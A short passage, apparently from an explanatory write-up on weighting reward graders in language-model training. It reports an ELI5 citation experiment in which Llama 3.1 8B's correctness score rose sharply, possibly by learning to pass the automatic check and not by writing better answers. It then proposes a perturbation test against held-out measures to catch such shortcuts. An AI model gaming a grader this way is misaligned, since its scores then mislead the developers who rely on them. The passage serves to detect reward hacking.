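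Their citation experiment contains a possible warning sign. On ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.7 for correctness before training and 14.8 after training with equal weights. The two methods that favour low scores raised it to 49.7 and 65.3. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained with the same methods, stayed between 21 and 24. Llama may have learned to write much better answers, or it may only have learned to pass the automatic check for whether an answer supports the expected claims. The experiment used the same check for training and testing, so we can't tell from the scores which happened.

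Developers can run the perturbation test before letting an automatic rule set the weights. If adding a little weight to a grader's score raises both that score and a held-out measure of the same quality, adding more is reasonable for now. If only the score rises, developers should repair the grader or cap its weight. They need to repeat the test during training because the model may learn new shortcuts.
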